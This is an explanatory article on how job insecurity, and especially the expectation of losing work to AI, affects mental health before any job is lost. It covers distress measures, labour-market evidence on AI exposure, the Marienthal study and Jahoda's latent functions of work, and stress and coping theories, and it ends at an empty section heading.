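# Mental health effects of expecting automation before any job is lost

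## Job insecurity, unemployment and the fear of automation

Job insecurity is an employed person's perception that they may lose their job, or that the job may lose features they value. Psychologists and economists have studied its effects on health since the 1980s, mostly in connection with recessions, plant closures and corporate downsizing. Since ChatGPT was released in November 2022, artificial intelligence (AI) has given workers a new reason to feel insecure about their jobs.

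A 38-year-old payroll administrator with a permanent contract might expect AI to do their job within five years, and might sleep badly and put off buying a flat as a result. A national statistics office would still record them as employed if they had done any paid work in the past week. To count as unemployed, a person must, broadly, have no job, have looked for one in the past four weeks and be free to start soon. If the administrator becomes depressed now because they expect to be laid off, they won't appear in the unemployment figures until the layoff happens, if it ever does.

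Researchers use the term "anticipation effect" for a change in mental health that happens before an event because a person expects it. Anticipation effects of job loss could reach a very large number of people, because most people in the labour force have jobs. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the average unemployment rate was 5.2% at the end of 2019, according to IZA World of Labor's research review *Health effects of job insecurity*. That is around eighteen employed people for every unemployed one, so a modest effect on each employed person could add up to as much distress as a severe effect on each unemployed person.

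### Kinds of job insecurity

Quantitative job insecurity is the perceived threat of losing a job, while qualitative job insecurity is the perceived threat of losing valued features of a job one keeps, such as skill, pay or autonomy. The payroll administrator might feel only the qualitative kind if they expect to keep the job but spend their days checking a machine's output for less money.

Within each kind of job insecurity, researchers separate the belief that a loss is likely from worry about it. Someone a year from retirement may think a layoff is likely but not mind much, while a single parent with a mortgage may lie awake over a one-in-twenty chance. A widely used questionnaire by the Belgian psychologist Hans De Witte covers both. Respondents rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "There is a chance that I will soon lose my job" (belief) and "I feel insecure about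 the future of my job" (worry). The matching questionnaire for qualitative insecurity includes "There is a chance that my job will change in a negative way" and "I worry about what my job will look like in the future". Researchers usually average the answers into one score per questionnaire, so a middling score can come from someone who expects a loss but isn't worried, or from someone who is worried but thinks a loss is unlikely.

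Nawrocka, De Witte and colleagues (2023), in *A Person-Centered Approach to Job Insecurity*, gave both questionnaires to 3,694 employees of thirteen Belgian organisations up to three times, about six months apart. On average, the employees felt more threat to the features of their jobs than to the jobs themselves. When an employee's fear of losing the job (quantitative insecurity) rose above its usual level, their worry about the job's features tended to be above its usual level six months later. Higher than usual worry about features did not predict greater fear of job loss later. These within-person estimates compare the same person at different times, which removes stable differences between people. About two-thirds of the variation in quantitative insecurity was between employees, and the rest was change within the same employee over time. A simple comparison of insecure and secure workers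 will therefore reflect considerable differences in temperament and circumstance as well as any effect of the threat.

AI displacement worry is an employed person's expectation or fear that AI will eliminate their job. It is a form of job insecurity with a named cause. Researchers might measure the expectation by asking "How likely is it that AI will eliminate your job in the next five years?", or the fear by asking "How worried are you that it will?" The time horizon matters because the payroll administrator can truthfully disagree that they will "soon" lose their job. De Witte's belief items may therefore miss them, although the worry items should not.

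*No security* (2002), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), linked job insecurity to poorer health and suggested that studies that ask only one question about insecurity may understate such links. One plausible reason is that a single answer carries more random error than an average of several, and random error weakens correlations. Many polls on AI also rely on a single question.

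### Measuring distress

Psychological distress means symptoms of anxiety and low mood that people report on a questionnaire. Much of the research on work and mental health relies on four questionnaires.

| Measure | Questions | Period | Scoring | Common cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHQ-12 (General Health Questionnaire) | 12 | Recent weeks, compared with usual | 0–12 or 0–36; higher is worse | Often 3 or 4 on the 12-point version |
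| K6 (Kessler scale) | 6 | Past 30 days | 0–24; higher is worse | 13 for serious distress |
| SF-12 mental component score | 12, with most weight on the mental-health answers | Usually past four weeks | US population average 50, standard deviation 10; higher is better | No single standard |
| CES-D (Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale) | 20 | Past week | 0–60; higher is worse | 16 |

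The K6 measures how often a person felt nervous, hopeless, restless, worthless, too depressed for anything to cheer them up, or that everything was an effort. The GHQ-12 covers lost sleep, strain, concentration and enjoyment of daily activities, with answers such as "no more than usual" or "rather more than usual". Because of that wording, it detects recent changes well but chronic distress less well, since a person who has worried for three years may now regard worry as usual. This is a real limitation for studying the fear of AI, which can last that long. Higher scores indicate better mental health on the SF-12 but worse mental health on the other three scales, so a negative effect on the SF-12 and a positive effect on the GHQ-12 both mean that people feel worse.

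A high score means that a person reports more symptoms than most people do, but it is not a diagnosis of depression or an anxiety disorder. To diagnose either, a clinician would also ask how long the symptoms have lasted, how much they interfere with daily life, and whether something else, such as bereavement or a thyroid problem, explains them. Cut-offs also produce false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers have a disorder, and 80 of them score above the cut-off, along with 180 of the 900 healthy workers. Fewer than a third of the 260 workers with high scores then have the disorder. A high score also doesn't show what caused the symptoms, since a worker who worries about AI can score high because of a divorce.

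### Reading the size of an effect

Studies report their results in different units, and the same finding can look large in one and small in another. Suppose 30 of 100 insecure workers score above a cut-off for distress, compared with 20 of 100 secure workers.

The percentage-point effect is the difference between the two shares. Here that is 30% minus 20%, or 10 percentage points, which means 10 more distressed people per hundred.

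An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, where the odds are the number of people above the cut-off divided by the number below it. The odds are 30/70, or 0.43, for the insecure workers and 20/80, or 0.25, for the secure workers, which gives an odds ratio of 1.7. The insecure workers are 50% more likely to be distressed (30% against 20%), so reading the odds ratio as "70% more likely" overstates the difference. An odds ratio also doesn't show how common the problem is. If the shares were 3% and 2%, the odds ratio would still be about 1.5, but the difference would be one person in a hundred.

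A standardised mean difference compares average scores and does not use cut-offs. If insecure workers average 12.5 on the 36-point version of the GHQ-12, secure workers average 11, and the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores) is 5, the standardised mean difference is 1.5/5, or 0.3. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare GHQ-12 results with CES-D results. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

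The rule of thumb for effect sizes can mislead when an effect reaches many people. IZA World of Labor describes an Australian study that followed workers over time and measured their mental health on a 100-point scale related to the SF-12. Workers who thought they had a 50% chance of losing their job within a year, but were sure they would find another as good, scored about an eighth of a standard deviation worse than workers in secure jobs. That difference is less than "small", but if scores follow a bell curve and 16% of secure workers fall beyond a cut-off for distress, it would raise the share to about 19%, an odds ratio of about 1.25. Among a million workers who feel that insecure, about 30,000 more would fall beyond the cut-off.

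### Fear of AI and measured job losses

Public concern about AI and jobs is widespread. In France 62% of people think that AI puts jobs at risk, according to a 2025 survey cited in DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury, which itself regards the net effect on employment as uncertain. (The survey result concerns jobs in general. A person can hold that view and feel quite safe in their own.)

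Economists usually look for actual effects by comparing occupations by their exposure. Occupational exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could perform, whether or not anyone uses the technology that way. Payroll administrators have high exposure, and roofers have low exposure.

The most prominent American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It found no evidence of widespread job displacement up to June 2026. Total employment in the sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4%. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment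 in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young workers. Employees leaving or losing jobs contributed little, so the figure does not mean that AI has cost a fifth of young people their jobs. It is also unclear whether AI caused the gap. Evidence that it did is that the declines cluster in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, and that the gap persists when the economists exclude technology firms and computer occupations. However, the gap shrinks once they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records do. *No Widespread Displacement, but the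 AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the revised paper, adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. The economists present their results as descriptive patterns, not as estimates of AI's effect.

France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. According to *IA générative*, a report on the research in the trade publication Le Monde Informatique, hiring of 21- to 29-year-olds on permanent contracts was down 28% by March 2026 in the most exposed occupations, against 7.5% in the least exposed. Yet total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported intensive use of AI and other firms.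 Endings of permanent contracts also fell, by 23% for young people in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed, which suggests that those who already had jobs were staying in them.

In Canada, the evidence that AI has reduced hiring is weaker. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. An earlier Statistics Canada study, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. Mehdi and Frenette could not say whether recent trends reflected AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population change or trade tensions with the United States.

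Bank of Canada economists looked instead at movements into and out of work, and found more cause for concern. They compared the estimated chances of finding a job for unemployed people from an occupation fully exposed to AI and those from one with no exposure. The exposed group's chance was 2.2 percentage points lower in 2015–19 and 13.9 points lower by 2025. These gaps are upper bounds, because no real occupation sits at either extreme, and the economists do not attribute the whole change to AI. The gap in the rate at which employed people left or lost their jobs barely changed, from 0.0 to 0.1 points.

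The evidence is mixed on whether AI has reduced hiring of young people, and by how much. The evidence on layoffs is more consistent, and none of these studies finds a wave of them among people who already have jobs in exposed occupations. Workers like the payroll administrator fear more job loss than has been measured.

The fear may still be rational. The administrator's forecast is about the next five years, so payroll records up to mid-2026 cannot refute it. Workers' expectations do help predict job loss, at least over short periods. According to IZA World of Labor, people who report a high chance of losing their job in the coming year are much more likely than others to lose it. Nobody has yet been able to test five-year expectations about AI in the same way. And if the Canadian estimates are even roughly right, a payroll administrator who lost their job now would find it harder to get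 another than in 2019. Psychologists call a worker's own estimate of their chance of finding another job their employability, and it can fall even while their current job is safe.

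## What employment provides besides income

If the payroll administrator lost their job, they would lose their salary, but also a reason to get up at seven, the company of their colleagues and a ready answer when someone asks what they do. Much of the research on these other losses goes back to a study of an Austrian village in the early 1930s and the theory that one of the researchers, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, later developed from it.

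### The Marienthal study

Marienthal, a village near Vienna, had about 1,500 inhabitants and one large employer, a textile factory. The factory's spinning mill closed in July 1929, and its looms stopped in February 1930. When researchers arrived at the end of 1931, three-quarters of the 478 households were living on unemployment relief.

*Marienthal* (1933), by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, combined statistics with close observation. Their team compiled a file on every household, recorded 62 life histories, asked 80 people to write out how they had spent a day, and went through the records of the library and the political clubs. The team also distributed second-hand clothes, taught dressmaking and arranged free medical consultations, because they did not want to be there only as reporters, and they took notes as they went.

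The unemployed men had more free time than ever before, which Jahoda and her colleagues called a "tragic gift", and most of them did very little with it. From a window on the main street, the researchers watched a hundred people go by. About two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice, compared with 5 of the 32 women. One 33-year-old man recorded on his time sheet that he spent an hour walking home from a park 300 yards away, and he described part of his morning with the words "In the meantime midday comes around". Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them.

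The women still had a daily routine because they had households to run. The researchers called them "merely unpaid, not really unemployed". Yet nearly all of them wanted to go back to the factory, even though working there had meant eight-hour shifts followed by housework late into the night. "It's not only for the money," said a 29-year-old who felt stuck at home. They had lost their wages and workmates but kept their routine, so a person can evidently lose some benefits of a job without losing others.

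Marienthal was one very poor village where almost everyone lost their jobs at once. The researchers had some written records of life before then, such as the library's, but otherwise had to rely on people's memories, which may have been too favorable.

### Jahoda's six functions

Jahoda set out her theory, the latent deprivation model, in the early 1980s. From the American sociologist Robert Merton she borrowed a distinction between the manifest functions of an institution, which are obvious and intended, and its latent functions, which are hidden and unintended. The manifest function of employment is income. Jahoda argued that jobs also meet five psychological needs, although nobody designed them to:

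- Time structure. Schools and then employers organise people's days from early childhood, so most adults have had little practice at doing it themselves.
- Social contact. A job brings regular contact with people outside the family.
- Collective purpose. Working with others towards a shared goal lets people feel useful.
- Status. Other people respect almost any job more than they respect unemployment, and their respect affects how a person sees themselves.
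- Activity. Jahoda thought that people tend to be idle unless someone else sets them goals.

An unemployed person could get some of these from a hobby, such as a choir that meets on Tuesdays and gives concerts. But Jahoda doubted that many people could replace a job this way, because nothing compels them to keep a hobby up. The payroll administrator needs the wage, so they go to work even on days when they would rather stay in bed, and they get the routine and the contact with colleagues as a result. A choir member can skip rehearsal when they feel low, which may be when they need it most.

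Volunteering seems to provide some of the latent functions of work, meaning its benefits besides income. *More evidence on the latent benefits of work*, a longitudinal study of 110 people in Germany and 377 in Britain, linked volunteering to more collective purpose and social contact in Germany, and to more time structure and activity in Britain. The difference could be due to the kinds of volunteering people did or to chance. The psychologist Andrea Zechmann told the news site PsyPost that it is still unknown whether voluntary work or training courses can provide enough of these functions to keep people healthy.

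### How well the theory fits the data

In *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023) pooled 106 studies of Jahoda's six functions, published between 1980 and 2019. Employed people reported more of each function than unemployed people. The table gives this gap as a standardised mean difference (d). The link with mental health is how many standard deviations better mental health is, on average, among people who score one standard deviation higher on that function and the same on the other five.

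| Function | Gap between employed and unemployed people (d) | Independent link with mental health | Gap × link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (lack of financial strain) | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

A gap of 0.94 means that the average employed person reports more status than about 83% of unemployed people. Estimates of this gap varied widely between studies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.47 to 1.42.

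The last column is a rough calculation that does not come from Paul and colleagues. It multiplies the first two figures to estimate how much each loss might matter to someone who becomes unemployed, on the generous assumption that the links are causal. By this estimate, losing all six functions would worsen a person's mental health by a little under half a standard deviation, and income and status would account for more than half of that. Unemployed people report much less activity, but this adds very little to the estimate because activity has only a weak independent link with mental health.

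Together the six functions explained 19% of the variation in mental health. That's a respectable share for one theory, but most of the variation reflects other factors, including illness, relationships, temperament and measurement error.

The data are also largely correlational. Paul and colleagues used only one round of answers from each study, even where the original researchers had followed people over time. A depressed person may describe the same week as emptier and lonelier than someone else would, which would produce these correlations even if the functions had no effect on mood. Zechmann and Paul avoided part of this problem in a six-wave study that began with 1,061 people. According to the summary in *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* (Bähr, Batinic and Collischon, 2022), finding a job predicted gains in the latent functions, and those gains reduced distress.

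The figures for status are the least reliable. Researchers mostly use one of two questionnaires to measure the latent functions. Status correlated with mental health at 0.44 on one and 0.17 on the other, and Paul and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also found some signs of publication bias, but the main results all remained after they corrected for it.

### Retirees, students and homemakers

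Unemployed people might report little status or purpose because they have no job, as Jahoda thought, or because of something specific to unemployment, such as stigma. Retirees, students and homemakers help separate these explanations because they don't have jobs either, but few people look down on them for it. If employment is the main source of the latent functions, these groups should be short of them too.

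Retirees reported fewer latent functions than employed people did, by 0.70 standard deviations, which is about the same as the overall gap for unemployed people (0.61). The difference for retirees was largest in social contact (1.05) and activity (0.97). Students were only slightly behind employed people (0.18), mainly in time structure and collective purpose. The estimated gap for homemakers was 0.25, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true gap could be zero or as large as the one for unemployed people.

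Paul and colleagues argue that the students and homemakers fit the theory better than they seem to. A university, like a workplace, has timetables, deadlines and classmates, and many homemakers today are on parental leave and will return to their jobs. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because low scores in a group without jobs count as support, while high scores can be attributed to the group's closeness to employment.

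Retirees pose a more serious difficulty. If they lack the latent functions as much as unemployed people do, they should be about as distressed, apart from the effect of money. But an earlier study that Bähr and colleagues cite found that long-term unemployed people become substantially more satisfied with their lives when they retire. Retirement gives them a respectable answer when people ask what they do, and may give them a steadier income, but it provides no new workmates or reason to get up. In Paul and colleagues' data, too, retirees reported far more status than unemployed people (a gap of 0.72) and somewhat less social contact.

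### Poverty, planning and vitamins

The British psychologist David Fryer, who published a critique of Jahoda in 1986, thought she had underrated poverty. In his agency restriction account, people are agents who make plans and try to carry them out, and unemployment harms them by making this impossible. Someone with very little money, and no idea when they will have more, can't start a course or promise their children a holiday. Jahoda might say that the men on Marienthal's main street were idle because no employer was setting them goals, whereas Fryer's account suggests they were idle because almost anything they might have planned cost money.

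Some of the Marienthal evidence supports Fryer. The researchers sorted families by attitude into "unbroken" (still making plans), "resigned", "in despair" and "apathetic". Average monthly income per adult (counting each child as a fraction of one) fell across these groups, from 34 schillings to 30, 25 and 19. Relief payments depended mainly on a person's past wages, family size and time out of work, so apathy is unlikely to have caused most of the difference in income. In *An unemployed village*, Lazarsfeld (1932) used this pattern to predict a psychological collapse as relief payments ran down.

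Peter Warr, another British psychologist, compared the features of a person's surroundings to vitamins. His list of nine overlaps heavily with Jahoda's and includes money, social contact, a valued social position, and opportunities for control and for using one's skills. Too little of any of them is bad for mental health. Beyond a certain level, more of some vitamins makes no difference, and more of others does harm, as when a job sets so many goals that the worker can't meet them. Warr's model can therefore explain why some jobs make people ill, while Jahoda's mostly contrasts having a job with not having one. Warr's list also includes "environmental clarity", which covers how well people can foresee what will happen to them.

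Jahoda expected modern welfare states to protect unemployed people from the worst effects of poverty, but Paul and colleagues found that financial strain had the strongest independent link with mental health. They suggest that the hunger Jahoda saw in Marienthal led her to underestimate the milder poverty that remains in rich countries. Financial strain also had the strongest link with satisfaction with health in Bähr and colleagues' analysis of a 2020 survey of 9,303 people in Germany. In that survey, the six functions together accounted for 68% of the difference in mental health between unemployed people and full-time employees.

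That still allows the latent functions a large role, and the theories are mostly compatible, since a person can miss both their wages and their colleagues. For someone who still has a job, though, it matters a great deal which theory is right.

### What a threat can damage before the job ends

Suppose the administrator's employer announces that software will take over payroll in two years. The next morning the administrator still has the same salary, colleagues and reason to get up. If unemployment harms people by taking these things away, the announcement alone should do little harm. Yet the 2002 meta-analysis *No security* found that insecure workers tend to be in poorer health. Either the threat of losing a job erodes its benefits in advance, or it harms people in some other way, such as through the stress of waiting.

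There is some evidence that job insecurity erodes these benefits. Selenko and Batinic (2013), in *Job Insecurity and the Benefits of Work*, surveyed employees twice, with 295 in the first round and 236 in the second. Those who felt less secure reported poorer access to the benefits of work, and this partly accounted for their poorer mental health. But according to *Job Insecurity*, a later seminar presentation by Selenko, this explanation held only within the same round of answers, not from one round to the next. The effect may happen too quickly for two surveys to catch, or unhappy people may give gloomier answers to every question. The study may also have been too small, since the analysis over time included only 173 employees.

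In two Belgian studies, researchers instead asked employees about threats to the benefits of work. Vander Elst, Naeswall and colleagues surveyed 1,994 employees three times, six months apart, for *The Effect of Job Insecurity on Employee Health Complaints* (2016), which Selenko describes as replicating and extending the earlier result. A smaller study in Dutch, *Baanonzekerheid en mentaal welzijn gemedieerd door de bedreiging*, surveyed 788 employees once. Threats to income and threats to the latent functions explained about equal parts of the link between insecurity and mental health. These results are less informative than they look. Someone who expects to lose their job will almost automatically agree that they might lose their income and their workmates, so the questions come close to measuring job insecurity twice.

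The effect of a threat on each function must therefore mostly be inferred. Time structure and activity seem likely to continue until the job ends. The administrator still has to run the payroll at the end of the month, and may take on extra work to seem indispensable. Social contact should also continue, although colleagues who expect to compete for the remaining posts may trust each other less.

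Research on working from home gives some indirect support for this. Bähr, Batinic and Collischon (2026), in *Is working from home changing the meaning of work?*, studied 3,734 German office workers between 2020 and 2022. They found no clear change in any latent function, or in mental health, when people started or stopped working mainly from home. However, the within-person estimates were imprecise, and the questionnaire may be too blunt to detect such changes. If people keep their social contact when they stop going to the office, they probably also keep it after a worrying announcement. In the rough calculation above, time structure, activity and social contact account for only about a quarter of the harm of unemployment, so a threat that leaves all three intact could still do considerable damage.

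An administrator who expects their job to be automated still receives a full salary but can no longer count on it for a 25-year mortgage. Researchers usually measure the financial function of work by asking people whether they feel short of money, and a person who starts saving hard for a layoff may feel that way long before their pay stops.

Status is more exposed because it depends on what other people think. If newspapers keep listing payroll administration among the occupations that will disappear, friends may start to pity a payroll administrator who is still employed. Unemployed people became more satisfied when society reclassified them as retired, though their daily lives probably changed little, and a worse label might do harm in the same way. However, in the German survey of 9,303 people, status was not independently linked to satisfaction with health.

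Collective purpose depends on believing that one's work is worth doing. That is harder when an employer plans to hand the work to software, and harder still for someone who has to document their tasks so that the software can take them over. AI may weaken this belief more than a recession does. A builder who expects to be laid off in a recession can still think that houses are worth building and that people will want them again, but an administrator who believes that software will do their work better from now on can't take the same comfort. However, losing a job to a machine that replaces a whole occupation may feel less like a personal failure than being the only person on a team to be laid off. Surveys could test which effect matters more by asking insecure workers why they expect to lose their jobs.

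Selenko, Bankins and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, explain status and purpose in more detail. They argue that AI affects workers partly through their identity, meaning their sense of who they are at work, and that the effect depends on whether AI complements, replaces or creates tasks. One of their examples is a loan consultant who is proud of deciding on loans worth millions of euros, until the bank gives those decisions to an algorithm that nobody can explain. The consultant may keep the job and the salary, but has lost the part of the work they identified with. A surgeon who uses AI to analyse video during an operation could instead become better at the job and feel more like the surgeon they wanted to be. Selenko and colleagues expect the outcome to depend also on how fast the change comes, whether workers have a say in it, and whether they can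 learn new skills in a safe setting.

Most of this concerns qualitative job insecurity and changes that have already happened. But Selenko and colleagues include the "anticipated introduction" of AI among the events that make workers rethink who they are, so the loan consultant's trouble could begin with a rumour. Their paper builds a framework from earlier research but does not test that framework. They also wrote when AI systems mostly did single tasks, such as screening job applications. A consultant who loses one task can build a new identity around the others, but that would be harder if AI could do most of them.

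A threat to a job most obviously harms the worker's ability to plan. This ability is not among Jahoda's six functions, but it is central to Fryer's account and part of what Warr meant by clarity. A worker can lose it as soon as they believe the threat, while everything else about the job stays the same. The administrator in the example has already put off buying a flat.

In Marienthal, losing hope for the future may have hurt people separately from losing money. In the first months after the factory closed, people still had savings and decent clothes, but they reacted more desperately than two years later, when they were much poorer. The Theatre Club staged only four productions in 1929 because, its president recalled, everyone suddenly thought they were going to starve. It staged ten in 1930. Jahoda and colleagues concluded that hopelessness had paralysed people more in those months than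 deprivation had. For this, they relied on the memories of villagers who had already lost their jobs, so the evidence is only suggestive about people still waiting to lose theirs.

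## How the threat of losing a job causes distress

Psychologists usually explain the harm of job insecurity as a chain of events that starts with a sign that the job is at risk. The payroll administrator might hear a rumour about new software, watch an AI tool finish a task that used to take them all morning, or read a forecast that payroll jobs will disappear. They then judge how much they could lose and what they can do about it, and try to cope, perhaps by applying for other jobs or avoiding the news. If none of this removes the threat, they may stay tense for months or years. In this explanation, the lost sleep and low mood that distress questionnaires measure come mainly from this prolonged strain.

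Workers pick up signs that their jobs are at risk from outside the workplace as well as from management. In-Mind's *Job insecurity climate* describes how people hear about unemployment in the news or from worried relatives, and how colleagues can come to share a sense that their jobs are unsafe. But workers can react differently to the same facts. Reisel and Banai (2002), in *Job Insecurity Revisited*, recount a case study by the psychologist Jean Hartley, who interviewed line workers at a firm that would cease to exist within 18 months. She found that 37% of them felt little or very little job insecurity. Perhaps they didn't know what was coming, were in denial, or expected to find other work easily.

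### Threat multiplied by powerlessness

In 1984 the organisational researchers Leonard Greenhalgh and Zehava Rosenblatt described job insecurity as feeling powerless to keep a threatened job the way one wants it. In their model, insecurity depends on how severe the threat seems and how powerless the worker feels to resist it.

Susan Ashford, Cynthia Lee and Philip Bobko turned the model into a questionnaire in 1989. Respondents rate how important each of 17 job features is to them and how likely they are to lose it. They do the same for 10 events that threaten the job as a whole, such as a permanent layoff, and they answer 3 questions about powerlessness. The score is:

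Job insecurity = [Σ (importance of feature × likelihood of losing it) + Σ (importance of event × likelihood of event)] × powerlessness

Here Σ means adding up the products for all the features or all the events. Suppose the administrator and a colleague in the same office give identical ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, for two features and one event:

| | Importance | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
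| Interesting tasks | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Pay | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Permanent layoff | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Severity of threat | | | 41 |

The administrator has no say over the new software and rates their powerlessness at 4, so their score is 41 × 4, or 164. The colleague sits on the committee that will decide how the firm uses the software, rates their powerlessness at 2, and scores 82. Both face the same threat, but the administrator is twice as insecure on this measure.

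Multiplying severity by powerlessness also implies that powerlessness matters more when the threat is more severe. If the severity were 10 instead of 41, the same difference in powerlessness would put the two colleagues 20 points apart instead of 82. If the scores were added instead, the same difference in powerlessness would have the same effect at any severity.

Critics object that the questionnaire assumes that severity and powerlessness multiply instead of testing it, according to *Job Insecurity and the Changing Workplace* (Lee, Huang and Ashford, 2017), a review co-written by two of the questionnaire's designers. Researchers could test this by recording the two separately and checking whether their product predicts distress better than they do on their own.

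Multiplying the ratings also makes the scores depend on how the answers are numbered. The numbers on a rating scale only put answers in order, so a scale from 0 to 4 would work as well as one from 1 to 5. With the same answers on a 0–4 scale, the administrator would score 63 and the colleague 21, making the administrator three times as insecure instead of twice. Renumbering can even reverse the order of two workers. Someone who rates a loss as very important (5) but very unlikely (1) gets a product of 5, while someone who rates both at 2 gets 4. On the 0–4 scale, the first person gets 0 and the second gets 1.

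Multiplying likelihood by severity also loses information. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which workers with insecure contracts thought job loss more likely but less serious than permanent workers did, so the two groups could get the same score while facing quite different situations. The questionnaire also has more job features than events, so features can contribute up to 425 points to the severity total and events only 250, although most people would presumably rather lose part of a job than all of it.

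Reisel and Banai object instead that the formula leaves out worry. They would drop the multiplication and add a worker's perceived threat to their worry about it. Lee, Bobko and Chen defend the original in *Investigation of the multidimensional model of job insecurity*. They examined the questionnaire in the United States and China and concluded that it would be premature to drop either job features or powerlessness. Most researchers have dropped powerlessness anyway. Of the 130 studies since 2003 that Lee, Huang and Ashford reviewed, 47 used De Witte's four questions, which don't ask about powerlessness, and only 14 used all or part of the 1989 questionnaire.

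The evidence that control matters is better than the evidence for the formula. In a two-wave study that Lee, Huang and Ashford describe, insecurity reduced employees' perceived control, which in turn affected their exhaustion and vigour. The researchers found no effect in the opposite direction. Among Belgian workers, the link between insecurity and poor health was weaker for those with more control over their jobs, but not for those with more confidence in their ability to do them. That fits the administrator's situation, since being excellent at payroll doesn't stop an employer from buying software. However, the two-wave study treats powerlessness as a result of insecurity, whereas the 1989 formula treats it as a component of insecurity.

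### Why uncertainty makes coping harder

According to *Stress* in the Encyclopedia of Behavioral Medicine, the psychologist Richard Lazarus defined stress as a relationship between a person and their surroundings that the person considers important and that strains or exceeds their ability to cope. He and Susan Folkman divided this judgement into primary appraisal, in which the person considers what is at stake, and secondary appraisal, in which they consider what they can do about it. People then cope by acting on the problem, managing their feelings about it, or both.

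In *Appraisal, Coping, Health Status, and Psychological Symptoms*, Folkman, Lazarus and colleagues (1986) asked 150 adults about five stressful situations each. The researchers reasoned that people's appraisals and ways of coping can affect health only if they are fairly stable from one situation to the next. By that reasoning, the administrator is unlikely to become ill from one bad rumour, but might from reacting the same way to every rumour for five years.

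Primary and secondary appraisal resemble Greenhalgh and Rosenblatt's severity and powerlessness, but the two accounts differ on what happens when a loss becomes certain. An administrator who knows their job will end on 30 June can look for work, cut their spending and tell their family. If they think it might end at some point in the next five years, they don't know whether to retrain, what to retrain for, or whether they would be leaving a good job unnecessarily. It is clearer what to do about other problems at work, such as a heavy workload.

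Suppose the administrator in the worked example gets a letter confirming the layoff. The likelihood of a layoff rises from 3 to 5, which raises their score from 164 to 204. Under appraisal theory, their distress could still fall, because they can now prepare. Selenko cites evidence that employees who learn they will be laid off improve compared with those who remain uncertain.

If job insecurity is distressing because of the uncertainty, it should be worst for people who find uncertainty hard to bear. Blanuša, Barzut and Knežević (2021), in *Intolerance of Uncertainty and Fear of COVID-19 Moderating Role*, tested this with 525 employed people in Serbia in April 2020. More insecure workers were generally more distressed, except among those who both tolerated uncertainty well and had little fear of the virus. Distress was more strongly related to how threatened people felt than to how likely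 they thought they were to lose their job. Feeling threatened may matter more than expecting to lose a job, but the threat scale included statements such as "Thought about staying without a job terrifies me", which come close to measuring distress itself. The study was also a single online survey conducted early in the pandemic.

In contrast, an earlier Italian study cited by Blanuša and colleagues found that job insecurity was related to poorer mental health only among people who scored low on need for closure, a broader trait that includes dislike of ambiguity. So it is still unclear whether people who hate uncertainty suffer more from insecure jobs.

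### Running down resources, and being stuck between roles

Stevan Hobfoll's conservation of resources theory focuses less on how people interpret events than on what they have. People try to keep and build up things they value, such as savings, skills, friendships and a steady job, and they become stressed when they lose them or might lose them. Nawrocka and colleagues explain that these resources tend to come in groups, which Hobfoll calls caravans. A worker worried about losing a job may realise that the salary, the colleagues and the company car would go with it. People who have already lost some resources are also more vulnerable to losing others.

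On this theory, the same threat should harm a single parent with no savings more than someone with a year's salary saved and a working partner. Coping can also make things worse, because it uses up resources. Lee, Huang and Ashford describe a study in which insecure employees let work spread into their private lives and made less use of their employers' support for life outside work, which led to more conflict at home and more exhaustion. In another study, insecure workers were more likely to cut back on groceries and to make sacrifices over buying a home, marrying or having children. These choices may be prudent, but they mean giving something up before any job is lost.

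The evidence for a downward spiral is weaker. Nawrocka and colleagues expected fear of losing features of a job to grow into fear of losing the job itself, but their Belgian data did not support this.

A third account, from Jacobson, co-author of a 1991 book on job insecurity, argued that the distress comes from the worker's social role. Someone who loses their job moves from the role of employee to that of unemployed person. The new role is unwelcome, but other people recognise it, and it comes with sympathy, perhaps benefits, and an obvious task. An insecure worker is stuck between the two roles. They have to behave like a committed employee while preparing to lose the job, and friends have no particular reason to ask how they are coping. *Perceived job insecurity, unemployment and depressive symptoms* (Kim and von dem Knesebeck, 2015) adopts Jacobson's claim that expecting to be jobless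 can harm mental health about as much as being jobless, because it is a prelude to unemployment and the future remains uncertain.

These theories also differ on when the layoff letter should help. If Lazarus and Folkman are right, it should help most when it tells the administrator what to prepare for. If Hobfoll is right, it should help mainly people who have the savings or contacts to prepare. Role theory suggests it could help even an administrator who has neither, because they and everyone around them could start treating the job as over.

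### When the job stays but gets worse

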